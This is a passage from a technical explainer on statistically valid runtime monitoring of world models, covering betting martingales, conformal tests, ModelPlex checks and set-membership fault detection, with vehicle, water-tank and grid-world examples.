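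By Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, the probability that such a gambler's wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 unit and plans to quit on reaching 100. Choosing when to quit doesn't turn a fair game into a favourable one, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. If the gambler reaches 100 units with probability p, the expected final wealth is at least 100p, so p can be at most 1%. An operator who raises the alarm at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, even when checking after every stop.

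If the true miss rate is 30%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.3 × ln 4 + 0.7 × ln 0.842 ≈ 0.296

per stop. Since ln 100 is 4.61, the wealth reaches 100 units in about 16 stops. On ice, where every stop is a miss, it takes only four, because 4⁴ is 256.

The choice of bet determines which failures the test can detect. The bet with multipliers 4 (0.20/0.05) and 0.842 (0.80/0.95) is the best one against a miss rate of 20%. The best bet against 30% would use 6 and 0.737 and save one or two stops. But the original bet breaks even at a miss rate of about 11%, so if the true rate is 10%, twice the permitted rate, the gambler slowly loses money. Developers therefore divide the starting money among several bets or adjust the bet as results come in. Both methods are valid as long as the gambler fixes each bet before seeing its outcome.

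### Why a 5% average is not enough

Ville's inequality requires the chance of a miss to be at most 5% at every stop, given everything that has happened before, not just 5% on average. If misses cluster, for example on wet days, a gambler can profit by raising the stake after each miss, even when the bound's long-run miss rate is exactly 5%.

Ordinary conformal coverage doesn't meet this condition, even if the environment never changes, because it is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration stops, a true miss rate of 7.2% is only one standard deviation above the 5% target, and the rate stays there for as long as the vehicle uses the same bound. A gambler who adjusted the bet to a 7.2% miss rate would reach 100 units in about 1,000 stops, giving the operator a false alarm.

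The developer can reduce this risk by using the second-largest of the 99 calibration errors as the bound instead of the fifth-largest. If stops are independent, the probability that the true miss rate is at most 5% is then about 96%. However, the wider bound gives the planner less room.

### Building a conformal test martingale

Conformal test martingales solve the problem differently, by betting on the rank of each new error instead of on misses. Vovk and colleagues describe the construction. The monitor first gives every observation a score, such as the signed residual of a stop. It then compares the newest score with all the scores so far, including the calibration scores and the newest one itself, and computes

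p = (number of smaller scores + θ × number of equal scores) / n,

where n is the number of scores and θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the data are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank, whatever the order of the earlier ones. The p-values are then independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the gambler knows the odds of the next one given all those before it.

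Any non-negative function of p that averages 1 between 0 and 1 is a fair bet. A simple choice is 1 + ε(p − 0.5), which pays when p is high if ε is positive, and when p is low if ε is negative. Vovk and colleagues' Simple Jumper strategy starts with equal amounts of money in three accounts, which use ε = −1, 0 and 1. Before each observation, it takes 1% from every account and divides the total equally among the three. The account betting in the right direction grows, while the others always keep enough money to recover if the direction changes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a one-sided version that profits only from unusually large errors.

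Suppose the vehicle's monitor has 99 residuals from dry roads, all between −1 and 1 m/s², when the first icy stop gives −4 m/s². This is the lowest of 100 scores, so p is below 0.01, and a bet with ε = −1 multiplies the wealth by about 1.5. If every later stop is also icy, the wealth reaches 100 units after about 12 stops. With ε = −2, the most aggressive bet of this form, it takes about seven stops, but a single p-value of 1 would permanently reduce the wealth to zero.

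The rank test is slower to detect gross errors than betting directly on misses, which needed only four stops. But it can detect changes too small to cause misses. If worn brakes reduce the typical deceleration from 6 to 5.6 m/s², most stops still fall inside the bound, but the residuals rank lower and lower.

That also means the martingale tests whether the errors are still distributed as they were, not whether the bound still holds, so a change in the planner's choice of manoeuvres could set it off. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) notes that conformal test martingales do not in general distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. *WATCH* (2025), by Prinster, Han and colleagues, addresses this problem with a weighted version that adapts to mild shifts in the inputs.

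### Testing the method on wine

Vovk and colleagues tried their method on a public dataset of 4,898 white and 1,599 red wines, where the task is to predict each wine's quality rating. They trained models on white wines and then switched to red, so they knew exactly when the data changed. Each of the 1,000 simulations used 1,000 white wines for training, another 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 red wines for testing.

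With the alarm threshold set at 100 units, the median delay before an alarm was 55 red wines for a neural network and 70 for a random forest when the signed error was used. Using only the size of the error increased these delays to 88 and 222. For a support vector regressor, the delay rose from 156 to 720, and at least a quarter of the runs gave no alarm. Keeping the sign helps when errors shift in one direction, as they do on ice.

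The fastest score, with a median delay of 29 wines, measured only how far each wine was from the nearest training example and did not use the quality ratings. It detects unfamiliar inputs rather than failed predictions, so it would also react to an unfamiliar but harmless input, such as a brick street.

Vovk and colleagues turned this into a rule for when to retrain. The developer divides the training data into three parts, trains a model on each pair of parts, and uses the remaining part to calibrate a martingale for that model. The model in service is still trained on all the data. The developer retrains when two of the three martingales reach 100 units. Each martingale has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 by luck, so the expected number of false alarms is at most 0.03. Since retraining requires two alarms, the probability of retraining by luck is at most 1.5%.

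That part of the rule works well only early in a deployment, because a gambler who keeps betting against a correct model loses nearly all their money. In Vovk and colleagues' simulations, the Simple Jumper betting strategy had a median wealth of 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ units after a million normal observations. They estimate that a CUSUM test becomes better after roughly 1,000 observations.

The rule therefore includes a second test, which depends on whether the retraining date is fixed. If the developer wants to retrain at a fixed date, after a million observations, each martingale also gets a CUSUM test with an alarm threshold of 400,000. In simulations, this threshold gave each test less than a 1% chance of a false alarm over that period, so the whole rule has at most a 3% chance of triggering unnecessary retraining. If the date can vary, the developer uses the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with a threshold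 of one million. This procedure adds up the gains from all possible starting points, whereas CUSUM takes only the largest.

In the wine experiment, the change is abrupt and the true rating of every wine is available immediately. Abrupt changes also happen to vehicles, but slow brake wear would be harder to detect. Relying on immediate ratings is less of a limitation for a world model than for most AI systems, because the next observation usually shows whether the prediction was right.

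The order of the data is a bigger problem. Evening roads are colder than afternoon roads, so a day's stops are not exchangeable even when the model is sound. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding observations in randomly shuffled batches. This hides patterns within a batch, but the monitor must wait for each batch to be complete.

### How new data contaminate the comparison

Vovk and colleagues noticed that some of their martingales stopped growing partway through the red wines. The monitor adds every new score to the comparison set, so red wines look normal after enough of them.

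The same happens to the delivery vehicle. At the first icy stop, the comparison set contains 99 dry stops. After 100 icy stops, about half the set is icy, and the typical p-value has risen from below 0.01 to about 0.25. After 1,000 icy stops, it is about 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected when nothing has changed, so a gambler who hasn't won by then may never win.

The effect is worst when the change comes early. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* reports that conformal test martingales did not grow at all when a harmful shift was present from the first observation, and that most still missed a shift that came soon afterwards. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a similar limit for any monitor with a capped false-alarm probability and no prior knowledge of the data. If the change comes after a fixed number of observations, the monitor will always detect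 some changes with a probability no higher than its false-alarm cap. More data after the change don't help, because they provide no further information about what was normal before it. A developer should therefore start the comparison with calibration data from before deployment, and more of it is better.

### Comparing with a fixed reference set

Comparing every new error with the calibration set alone, and never adding to that set, can cause false alarms because the monitor reuses the same finite sample, with its accidental peculiarities, at every step. If the calibration errors happen to be slightly small, new errors will keep ranking slightly high, and the gambler will eventually profit although nothing has changed. The bound whose true miss rate is 7.2% has the same problem. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026)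 found too many false alarms with the fixed-set version even when the set was large.

Their solution is to charge the gambler for the uncertainty. With a reference set of n errors, the true rank of any new error (its rank among all possible errors under normal conditions) differs from its measured rank by at most

e = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

with a probability of at least 1 − δ for all possible errors at once. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, e is about 0.039. Apart from a scaling factor, the new bet is

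1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|e,

where p is the measured rank and η is the size and direction of the bet. The gambler pays |η|e every time and profits only if the ranks differ from 0.5 by more than e on average. Chance differences between the reference set and the normal data are then too small to exploit.

The developer draws a representative reference set with probability at least 1 − δ, and with such a set the test's probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the guaranteed overall limit is therefore 14.5%, not 5%. The actual rate seems far lower. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) ran the test on 1,100 simulated streams without a shift and got three false alarms.

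Because the reference set never changes, Shaer and colleagues could also prove that the test detects certain shifts. Let Δ be the distance between 0.5 and the average rank after the shift, minus e. If Δ is positive, the test raises an alarm with probability 1, in a time roughly proportional to 1/Δ². For example, if normally distributed errors move by one standard deviation, the average rank goes from 0.5 to 0.76, so Δ is about 0.22 with 1,000 reference errors and 0.14 with 100. Detection therefore takes about two and a half times as long with the smaller set. For shifts of less than about 0.14 standard deviations, even 1,000 reference errors do not guarantee detection.

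The bet also misses failures that leave the average rank unchanged, because it depends only on that average. If the vehicle's braking becomes erratic, with residuals of −3 and +3 m/s² equally often, the signed residuals still have an average rank of 0.5. Ranking residuals by absolute size would expose this failure, although doing so delayed detection in the wine experiment. A developer who expects both kinds of failure could run one monitor on signed residuals and another on absolute residuals, halving α for each.

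Shaer and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs corrupted with noise, blur, snow and other effects, using an image classifier's uncertainty as the score. Given at least 500 clean reference images, their test detected corrupted images faster than the standard martingale did. It was not faster with only 100, because e was then too large.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also keeps the reference set fixed but avoids the penalty. If nothing has changed, an exact formula gives the probability of the next rank given all the earlier ones, so the gambler can bet against those odds directly.

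### Restarting the bets

Even with a fixed reference set, the gambler loses money during a long normal period. With the bet that multiplies the gambler's wealth by 4 or 0.842, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.094 per stop while the miss rate is 5%. After 4,000 normal stops, a rise to 30% would take about 1,290 stops to detect, instead of 16. Shaer and colleagues reduce the losses by placing no bet when η is small, but this can also delay betting after a shift, and the right threshold depends on how long the normal period lasts.

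Starting a new gambler at every stop would be better, since one of them would then begin just after the shift with no losses to recover. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts do this in effect, and Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo generalised the idea as e-detectors. Each new gambler in an e-detector receives one unit of money, so after n stops the gamblers' expected total wealth is at most n if nothing has changed. If the alarm is raised when their total wealth reaches 10,000 units, the average run length without a change is at least 10,000 stops, but the probability of a false alarm has no cap.

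Liu and colleagues, in work dated October 2026, instead divide a single unit among all the gamblers who will ever start. The gambler who starts at step s receives

ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2))

and holds it in cash until then. These shares add up to exactly 1, so Ville's inequality applies to the total wealth and the cap is preserved. The shares also shrink slowly. The gambler who starts after 4,000 normal stops has about 2.5 millionths of a unit. With the same 4-or-0.842 bet, that gambler would need about 59 stops at a 30% miss rate to reach 100 units. After a million normal stops, it would take about 81.

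Like Shaer and colleagues, Liu and colleagues use a fixed reference set and charge gamblers for uncertainty, but they remove the settings a user would have to tune. Each gambler splits the money between cash, a bet that ranks will rise and a bet that they will fall. The split is an average of all possible fixed splits, weighted by how well each would have done since that gambler started.

They compared the three methods on simulated errors that shifted by one standard deviation, with 1,000 reference errors and α = 0.05. The median delays, in observations after the shift, were:

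| Normal observations before the shift | Restarting method | Conditional martingale | Standard martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |

The restarting method had little advantage when the shift came immediately, but after 4,000 normal observations it detected the shift four times as fast as the conditional martingale. The gap was smaller for slow drifts. For the slowest drift, the median delay was 88 observations with the restarting method and 179 with the conditional martingale. On ImageNet-C, after 8,000 clean images, the delays were 51 and 245 images, respectively. The restarting method therefore suits deployed systems, which usually work normally for a long time before something goes wrong.

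The main practical drawback is that the method needs more and more computation as the number of gamblers grows. Liu and colleagues' fast implementation needed 7.8 GiB of memory for 12,000 observations, and they estimate a limit of roughly 20,000 observations on a computer with 32 GiB. A vehicle that records 100 stops a day would reach that limit in 200 days, but one that checks ten predictions a second would reach it in 33 minutes. The theory also assumes that the errors follow a single fixed distribution after the shift, which isn't true of a gradual drift or a fault that comes and goes.

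Bhattacharyya and Ramdas had applied the same kind of restarting to the standard martingale a month earlier. They prove that, without restarting, the detection delay can be proportional to the length of the normal period. In one of their examples, the delay is at least about 9% of that length, or about 9,000 observations after a normal period of 100,000. Giving every new gambler a full unit turns their method into an e-detector.

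### Why delay must grow with time

Even the restarting method gets slower to detect a shift as the normal period before it gets longer, and Liu and colleagues prove that no monitor with a capped false-alarm probability can avoid this. The proof holds even if the monitor is given the distributions of errors before and after the shift.

The period from observation t to observation 2t can be divided into about t/d windows of d observations each. If no shift occurs, the probabilities of an alarm in the different windows add up to at most α, so in at least one window the probability is no more than about αd/t. If the shift happens just before that window, the monitor must have a good chance of raising the alarm within it to keep the delay below d. Only the d observations in the window differ from normal, so they must supply enough evidence to raise the probability of an alarm from αd/t to a substantial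 level. The evidence needed grows with the logarithm of t, so d must as well.

The average evidence per observation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability after the shift and its probability before. For miss rates of 30% and 5%, the divergence is 0.324, which is how much the CUSUM score gained per stop. Liu and colleagues show that, for some shift times, the expected delay must be at least on the order of ln(t/α) divided by this divergence. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas determine the exact constant for late shifts, where the shortest delay a monitor can reliably achieve approaches ln t divided by the divergence. Their method attains this delay.

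How much a cap delays detection depends mainly on how wrong the model is. Each tenfold increase in the length of the normal period adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the evidence needed. Gathering that extra evidence takes about seven more stops if the miss rate rises from 5% to 30%, less than one if every stop becomes a miss, as on ice, and about 610 if the rate rises only from 5% to 7%. An operator who needs to detect such a small change quickly would do better to accept occasional false alarms and use CUSUM or an e-detector.

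## Checking observations against the model behind a safety proof

The monitors described so far compare a model's new errors with its old ones, or with a stated miss rate. A safety proof relies on the model's transition rule, and a monitor that has this rule can check each observed transition against it directly. This check doesn't assume exchangeability, so a road that cools every evening causes no false alarms as long as the model allows for cold roads.

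### Deriving a runtime check from a verified model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) automatically derives such a check from a model that a theorem prover has already verified. In the paper's running example, a controller reads the level x of a water tank at least once every ε seconds and sets a flow f, positive for filling and negative for draining. In the model, the level changes at exactly the rate f, and the controller never chooses a flow above (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level. Even if the next reading comes a full ε seconds later, the level cannot have passed m by then. The theorem prover turns this argument into a proof that the level stays between 0 and m on every run of the model.

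The proof covers the real tank only while the tank behaves like the model. Watching for an overflow would be useless as a check, because the alarm would come too late. ModelPlex starts instead from a logical formula stating that at least one run of the model leads from the previous reading to the current one. Evaluating this formula directly would mean searching through possible runs and solving differential equations while the tank fills, so the theorem prover does that work beforehand. It reduces the control loop to a single pass, solves the equation for the water level and removes every condition that always holds. Only arithmetic remains:

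−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,  x′ = x + f·t,  x ≥ 0,  x′ ≥ 0,  0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

Here x′ is the new level, t is the time since the previous reading, and −1 is the fastest the outlet can drain. The prover also proves that the model allows any transition that passes this check.

Suppose m is 1, ε is 2 seconds and the level is 0.5. The controller may choose a flow of up to 0.25, and it chooses 0.2. Two seconds later the level should be 0.9, but if a faulty valve lets in an extra 0.05 per second, it is 1.0. The tank has not overflowed, but the check fails because no run of the model with a flow of 0.2 produces that reading. If the controller had chosen the maximum permitted flow of 0.25, the same fault would have raised the level to 1.1, and the tank would have overflowed.

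Mitsch and Platzer simulated an extra inflow of this size lasting two seconds. The check detected it at the next reading, and a fallback action kept the tank safe. They also ran a second monitor, which checks each command before it reaches the valves. It had caught an unsafe command earlier in the run, but it could not detect the extra inflow because the command was correct that time. *Simplex*, an older architecture for switching to a trusted controller, has the same limitation. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors differ from Simplex monitors partly because they check compliance with the whole model as well as the safety of the controls.

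If the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive readings passes the check, the system is provably safe at each reading. The guarantee does not cover the time between readings, when the level could rise above the maximum and fall back. It also does not cover the system after a failed check, since the deviation may already have caused an overflow.

Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor to cover the next cycle. It rejects any command that could become unsafe if the real flow differed from the commanded flow by up to a stated limit. With a limit of 0.05, the largest acceptable flow at a level of 0.5 falls from 0.25 to 0.2. The developer has to supply the limit, and Mitsch and Platzer state that no monitor can guarantee safety without one.

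The exact formula would fail constantly in practice, because no sensor reads exactly 0.9. Mitsch and Platzer therefore build sensor error, clock drift and flow disturbance into the model and derive a more permissive check, which passes if some disturbance within the limits explains the reading. The limit on flow disturbance caps how fast water may enter the tank but not how fast it may drain, since a leak cannot make the tank overflow.

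The delivery vehicle's developer could likewise state only the minimum deceleration that the proof needs, 5 m/s². If we ignore the time the brakes take to engage, full braking from 10 m/s must then reduce the speed to 9.5 m/s or less after 0.1 seconds. On ice the speed is 9.8 m/s, so a sufficiently accurate speed sensor would reveal the error after a single transition.

The method needs a model written as equations that a theorem prover can handle. Mitsch and Platzer's case studies, which included cruise control and train control, used verified models with 5 to 16 variables and constants. In the older of their two prototypes, the check for a whole model took 32 operations for the tank and 19,850 for a system that enforces speed limits. A computer can evaluate a formula that long quickly, but a learned world model that predicts video is far larger than these models.

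### When no single parameter value explains the data

ModelPlex's check looks at two consecutive readings at a time, so it can miss a contradiction between transitions that are each allowed. Suppose the model is

x′ = x + a·u + w,

where u is the command, w is noise of at most 0.1 in either direction, and a is a fixed but unknown number between 0.8 and 1.2. From x = 0 with u = 1, the model allows any outcome from 0.7 to 1.3. The system first moves to 1.25. Noise can account for at most 0.1 of that, so a must be at least 1.15. After returning to 0, the system receives the same command and moves to 0.7, which requires a to be at most 0.8. Each outcome is allowed, but no single value of a explains both, so together they falsify the model.

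A monitor can find such contradictions by keeping the set of parameter values that fit every observation so far. Each observation can rule out some values, and the monitor raises an alarm when none remain. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) credits this set-membership approach to Fogel (1979). *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020) gives a version for several parameters, in which each observation adds a few linear inequalities on the parameters. If the model and the assumed limit on the noise are correct, the true parameter value always stays in the set, so the monitor never raises a false alarm.

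The verdict depends on the assumption that a is fixed. Harirchi and Ozay (2016), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, let parameters take a different value at every step within their limits, which makes 1.25 and 0.7 compatible. The developer should check observations under the same assumption the safety proof uses. A proof that holds for every sequence of values between 0.8 and 1.2 still holds after both outcomes. It would not justify the next move if the controller had narrowed its estimate to between 1.15 and 1.2 after the first outcome and relied on that range to plan the move.

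Control engineers have long studied the general problem as model invalidation. *Model Validation* (Smith and Doyle, 1992) tests whether a model can reproduce a measured output with some combination of noise and changes to its dynamics, both within stated limits. Smith and Doyle point out that passing this test never validates the model, because an experiment not yet performed may still refute it.

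Smith and Doyle also proposed detecting faults by running the test continuously and tracking the smallest disturbance that would explain the data. In the example above, a noise limit of 0.275 would reconcile the two outcomes (with a = 0.975), almost three times the stated limit. A gradual rise in this number would suggest wear, and a sudden jump would suggest that something had broken, so tracking it is more informative than a bare alarm. However, their method assumes measurements in the frequency domain and noise of limited total energy, which they acknowledge is very restrictive.

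All set-membership methods are sensitive to a wrong noise limit. In a toy experiment in *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022), a measurement bias of just 0.05 made the set of possible parameter values shrink until it excluded the true one. The set was empty after 13 measurements, which would have triggered an alarm, but before that a controller could have relied on a small, wrong set. The paper recommends giving more consideration to probabilistic estimates for this reason.

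### Betting against a set of distributions

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) monitor models whose outcome probabilities the developer does not know exactly, in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*. Such a robust model gives a set of probability distributions for the next state after every history, as Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend. The real environment is consistent with the model if its true distribution is in the set at every step. The true distribution may be a different member of the set each time, much like Harirchi and Ozay's varying parameters.

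Their running example is an agent on a line of cells that tries to move left or right. In the original model, it moves as intended with probability 0.75 and slips one cell the other way with probability 0.25. The robust model widens the first probability to a range from 0.65 to 0.85. In reality, a wind adds 0.2 to the probability of moving right. An attempt to move right therefore succeeds with probability 0.95 and an attempt to move left with probability 0.55, both outside the range. (A wind that added only 0.05 would keep both probabilities inside the range, and a proof for the robust model would still hold.)

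The monitor uses the betting method described earlier, with one change. A bet assigns a payoff e(x) to each possible next state x, and it is fair only if

E[e(x)] ≤ 1 under every distribution in the set.

For an attempted move to the right, one fair bet multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.1 if the agent moves right and by 0.4 if it slips. The expected multiplier is highest when the probability of success is 0.85, the most the model allows, where it equals 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. By Ville's inequality, a monitor that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20 times the starting amount has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

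With the wind, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045 per step. If the agent always tries to move right, the alarm goes off after about 67 steps.

Some hypotheses that cover many distributions allow mismatches that other tests can detect but no betting monitor can. Kurečka and colleagues prove that this problem doesn't arise for polytopic models, whose sets consist of all mixtures of finitely many distributions. If a monitor of such a model has a capped false-alarm probability, some betting monitor with the same cap raises its alarm no later on any history the model allows. The proof relies on the environment being free to switch between allowed distributions at any step. Interval models like the one for the line are polytopic, so a developer loses nothing by considering only betting monitors. However, the theorem doesn't identify the best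 bet, and a poor one can make detection very slow.

### Two ways to construct a fair bet

A developer can choose any positive weights for how strongly to back each outcome and convert them into a fair bet. The simpler conversion, scaling, divides the weights by their highest expected value under any allowed distribution. For example, weights of 11 for moving right and 4 for slipping have a highest expected value of 9.95, so the payoffs are 1.106 and 0.402.

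The other conversion, reverse information projection, treats the weights as a guess q at the true distribution. It finds the allowed distribution p* that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p*, and the bet pays q(x)/p*(x). If q gives a 95% chance of moving right, p* gives 85%, so the bet pays 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.118 for moving right and 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.333 for slipping. If the guess is correct, this is the fastest-growing fair bet, and it reaches 20 units in about 59 steps.

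Projection is especially useful when there is nothing to detect. If q is already in the allowed set, then p* equals q and every payoff is 1, so the monitor's wealth cannot change. With the scaled bet above, the monitor would instead lose about 14% of its wealth in a typical step if the true probability of success were 0.75. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that, for polytopic models and any fair bet, some bet made by projection pays at least as much on every outcome.

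### What the bets should depend on

The monitor doesn't know about the wind in advance, so it has to learn which bets pay. Kurečka and colleagues compared several designs on a line of 13 cells, with an agent that tries to move left 90% of the time and a false-alarm cap of 5%. The average numbers of steps before an alarm were approximately:

| Monitor | What its bets depend on | Best fixed setting | While learning |
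|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The true probabilities, known in advance | 130 | – |
| Coordinate-based | Predicted probabilities and the agent's position | 175 | 350 |
| Score-based | Predicted probabilities only | 650 | 1,200 |
| Transition-wise | Each cell, action and next cell separately | – | 2,100 |

Even the ideal monitor needs 130 steps because attempts to move left provide less than half as much evidence per step as attempts to move right. The transition-wise monitor is slow because it learns about the wind separately in every cell, although the wind is the same everywhere. The coordinate-based monitor combines the evidence from all the cells, so it can learn a single rule, that the agent ends up to the right too often, and apply it along the whole line.

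*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the score-based design. Its monitor scores each prediction once the next state is known, to estimate how well the model's predicted distribution matches the real one. Kurečka and colleagues turned these scores into bets. The scores they used depend on the probability the model gave to the observed outcome, but not on which outcome it was. In the line world, the model gives one outcome a probability of 0.75 and the other 0.25, whichever way the agent tries to go, so the monitor can measure only how often the less likely outcome occurs.

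When the agent tries to move left 90% of the time, the less likely outcome occurs in 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 41% of steps. This is above the 35% that the robust model allows, so the monitor can eventually detect it. When the agent chooses left and right equally often, the less likely outcome occurs in 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 25% of steps, exactly as the original model predicts. The model is wrong about both actions, but the errors cancel out, so the score-based monitor can't detect them however long it runs. With the robust model, the same cancellation prevents the monitor from detecting the wind whenever the agent tries to move left between 25% and 75% of the time. An ideal monitor would need only about 83 steps to detect the wind when the agent chooses both actions equally often.

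### The mixture monitor and its results

In Kurečka and colleagues' own design, the developer chooses the features, which are the facts about a transition that the bets may use. The weight of each outcome is exp(φ·θ), where φ lists the outcome's features and θ is a list of parameters that all transitions share. The best θ is unknown, so before it starts, the monitor draws 300 values of θ at random and divides its money equally among them. It raises the alarm when their total money is high enough. The values whose bets succeed come to hold most of the money, and this form of learning does not weaken the false-alarm cap.

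Kurečka and colleagues prove that if the mixture covers all possible values of θ, the logarithm of its wealth falls behind that of the best fixed θ by at most an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each tenfold increase in steps raises this limit by about 2.3 per feature. The proof does not cover the approximation with 300 values. It also compares the mixture only with fixed values of θ that use the same features, and if those features don't reflect the error, even the best θ may not detect it.

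They tested the monitors on 925 instances in 23 simulated environments. Eighteen were Markov chains (systems that move between states at random with fixed probabilities) from standard benchmarks such as communication protocols. For these, they distorted the model's probabilities in nine ways. The other five were line and grid worlds with a wind that the model left out. They simulated 300 runs of 10,000 steps for each instance. The false-alarm rate stayed below the 5% cap in all 148 instances where the environment was consistent with the model.

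The detection comparison covered the 210,221 runs in which an ideal monitor raised an alarm. The mixture monitor, using only the model's predicted probabilities as features, missed 5.0% of these, compared with 15.8% for the score-based monitor and 21.5% for the transition-wise monitor. The mixture monitor's advantage in speed was less consistent. It was faster than the score-based monitor in 35.3% of runs and slower in 11.6%, and most of the rest were ties. The score-based monitor was faster with projection than with scaling in 77.2% of runs, but the choice made little difference to the mixture monitor.

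Position helped much more in the line and grid worlds. The mixture monitor that used it detected nearly twice as many runs as the version without it, 3.0 times as many as the score-based monitor and 5.6 times as many as the transition-wise monitor. These tests favour position as a feature because the wind always blew in one direction. A developer who doesn't know what kind of error to expect may choose less helpful features.

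The largest environment had almost 19 million states, and the mixture monitor averaged at most 6.5 milliseconds per step, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But the method requires a finite set of states with explicit limits on their probabilities. Kurečka and colleagues suggest that it could monitor the discrete parts of learned world models such as Dreamer, but they did not test this.

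### Testing only the condition a proof needs

A safety proof can still hold when the model behind it is wrong in some ways. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether the proof's certificate, a function of the system's state, falls on average by at least a stated amount at each step, rather than whether the whole model is correct. If the certificate does fall this way, the system has the property the developer set out to prove.

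In their example, a robot starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 forwards with probability 3/4 or slips 0.01 backwards with probability 1/4, so its expected distance falls by 0.005 per step. That is enough to prove that the robot will reach the target with probability 1. The monitor scores each slip 3/4 and each forward step −1/4, so the average score is zero at the assumed slip rate. If the monitor stakes half its wealth on each step, its wealth is multiplied by 1.375 after a slip and by 0.875 after a forward step. This bet is fair if the robot slips a quarter of the time and loses on average if it slips less often, so wealth does not grow steadily when the robot performs better than its model.

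The deployed robot first takes about 600 steps to cross flat ground, where the certificate's condition holds. Between 7 and 3 units from the target, it meets a slope where it slips more often. To find local violations like this one, Giacobbe and colleagues give more weight to recent observations and to those from nearby states, which improved detection in their experiments.

An alarm means that the proof no longer applies, but the robot may still be able to do its job. If the slip probability peaks at 0.4, the expected distance still falls by 0.002 per step at the steepest point, so the robot will reach its target, but more slowly than the certificate requires. An operator might respond to such an alarm by looking for another proof, if the robot can wait safely in the meantime. The narrower test does not replace monitoring the whole model if the planner uses other parts of it to choose actions.

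### Errors that leave no trace in the observations

Every monitor here depends on the variables it can observe. Suppose the water tank's sensor always reads 0.2 too low. The error cancels when the monitor subtracts one reading from the next, so each change in level matches the flow and passes ModelPlex's check. When the tank is full, the reading is still 0.2 below the maximum, so the controller can keep adding water. If the maximum level is the rim, the check first fails when the reading stops rising because water is spilling over.

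*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose monitor cannot measure every variable. The developer can make the controller leave a margin for a stated sensor error, but a constant offset larger than the margin could still go unnoticed. An independent second sensor would expose the offset. The delivery vehicle has a similar problem if its camera fails to detect a pole. The speed and braking readings still agree with the model, and the pole is missing from both the predictions and the observations.

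An error can also go undetected because the system never does anything that would reveal it, as when a car brakes too gently to reveal ice. In the set-membership example, suppose a fault reduces a to 0.5. With a command of u = 1, the faulty system moves by between 0.4 and 0.6, while the model allows only 0.7 to 1.3, so the first step reveals the fault. With u = 0.2, the faulty system moves by between 0 and 0.2, while the model allows 0.06 to 0.34. These ranges overlap, so the fault may go undetected however many steps the system takes.

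Harirchi and Ozay define a fault as T-detectable if no sequence of T observations is possible under both the sound model and the faulty one. The monitor is certain to detect such a fault within T steps, and it needs to keep only the last T observations. They suggest that a fault that never produces abnormal behaviour might not matter much in operation. That is reasonable for a machine that repeats the same movements, but a planner can issue a command it has never used before. Deliberate probing, such as braking hard for a moment on an empty street, could reveal such a fault sooner.

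## How well prediction error detects failures in robots and simulators

ModelPlex and the betting monitors for robust models need equations or explicit probabilities. Robots that work from camera images usually have neither. Their world models are neural networks that predict the next image or a compressed code for it, called a latent state. A monitor has only the network's prediction and the sensor readings that follow. Wang and colleagues list several systems from 2026 that compare the prediction with the readings while a robot is working.

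These monitors use two signals. The first is predicted uncertainty, a measure of how uncertain the network's prediction is. It is available before the robot acts, which leaves time to choose another action, but it gives no warning when a wrong prediction has low uncertainty, as in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. The second is realised error, the size of the residual, which is available only after the robot acts. It is direct evidence against the model, but by the time the delivery vehicle measures it, the vehicle is already sliding.

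Most of the experiments count task failures, such as a dropped cable, rather than wrong models. A robot can drop a cable just as its model predicted, or have a wrong model without dropping anything, so the detection rates only indirectly measure how well prediction error detects a wrong model.

### Realised error after a sudden change

*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) used DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a controller largely inside a learned world model. Developers normally discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running. At every step, it predicted the next 16 steps. The monitor averaged the absolute differences between these predictions and the observations, so the score for each step was complete only 16 steps later.

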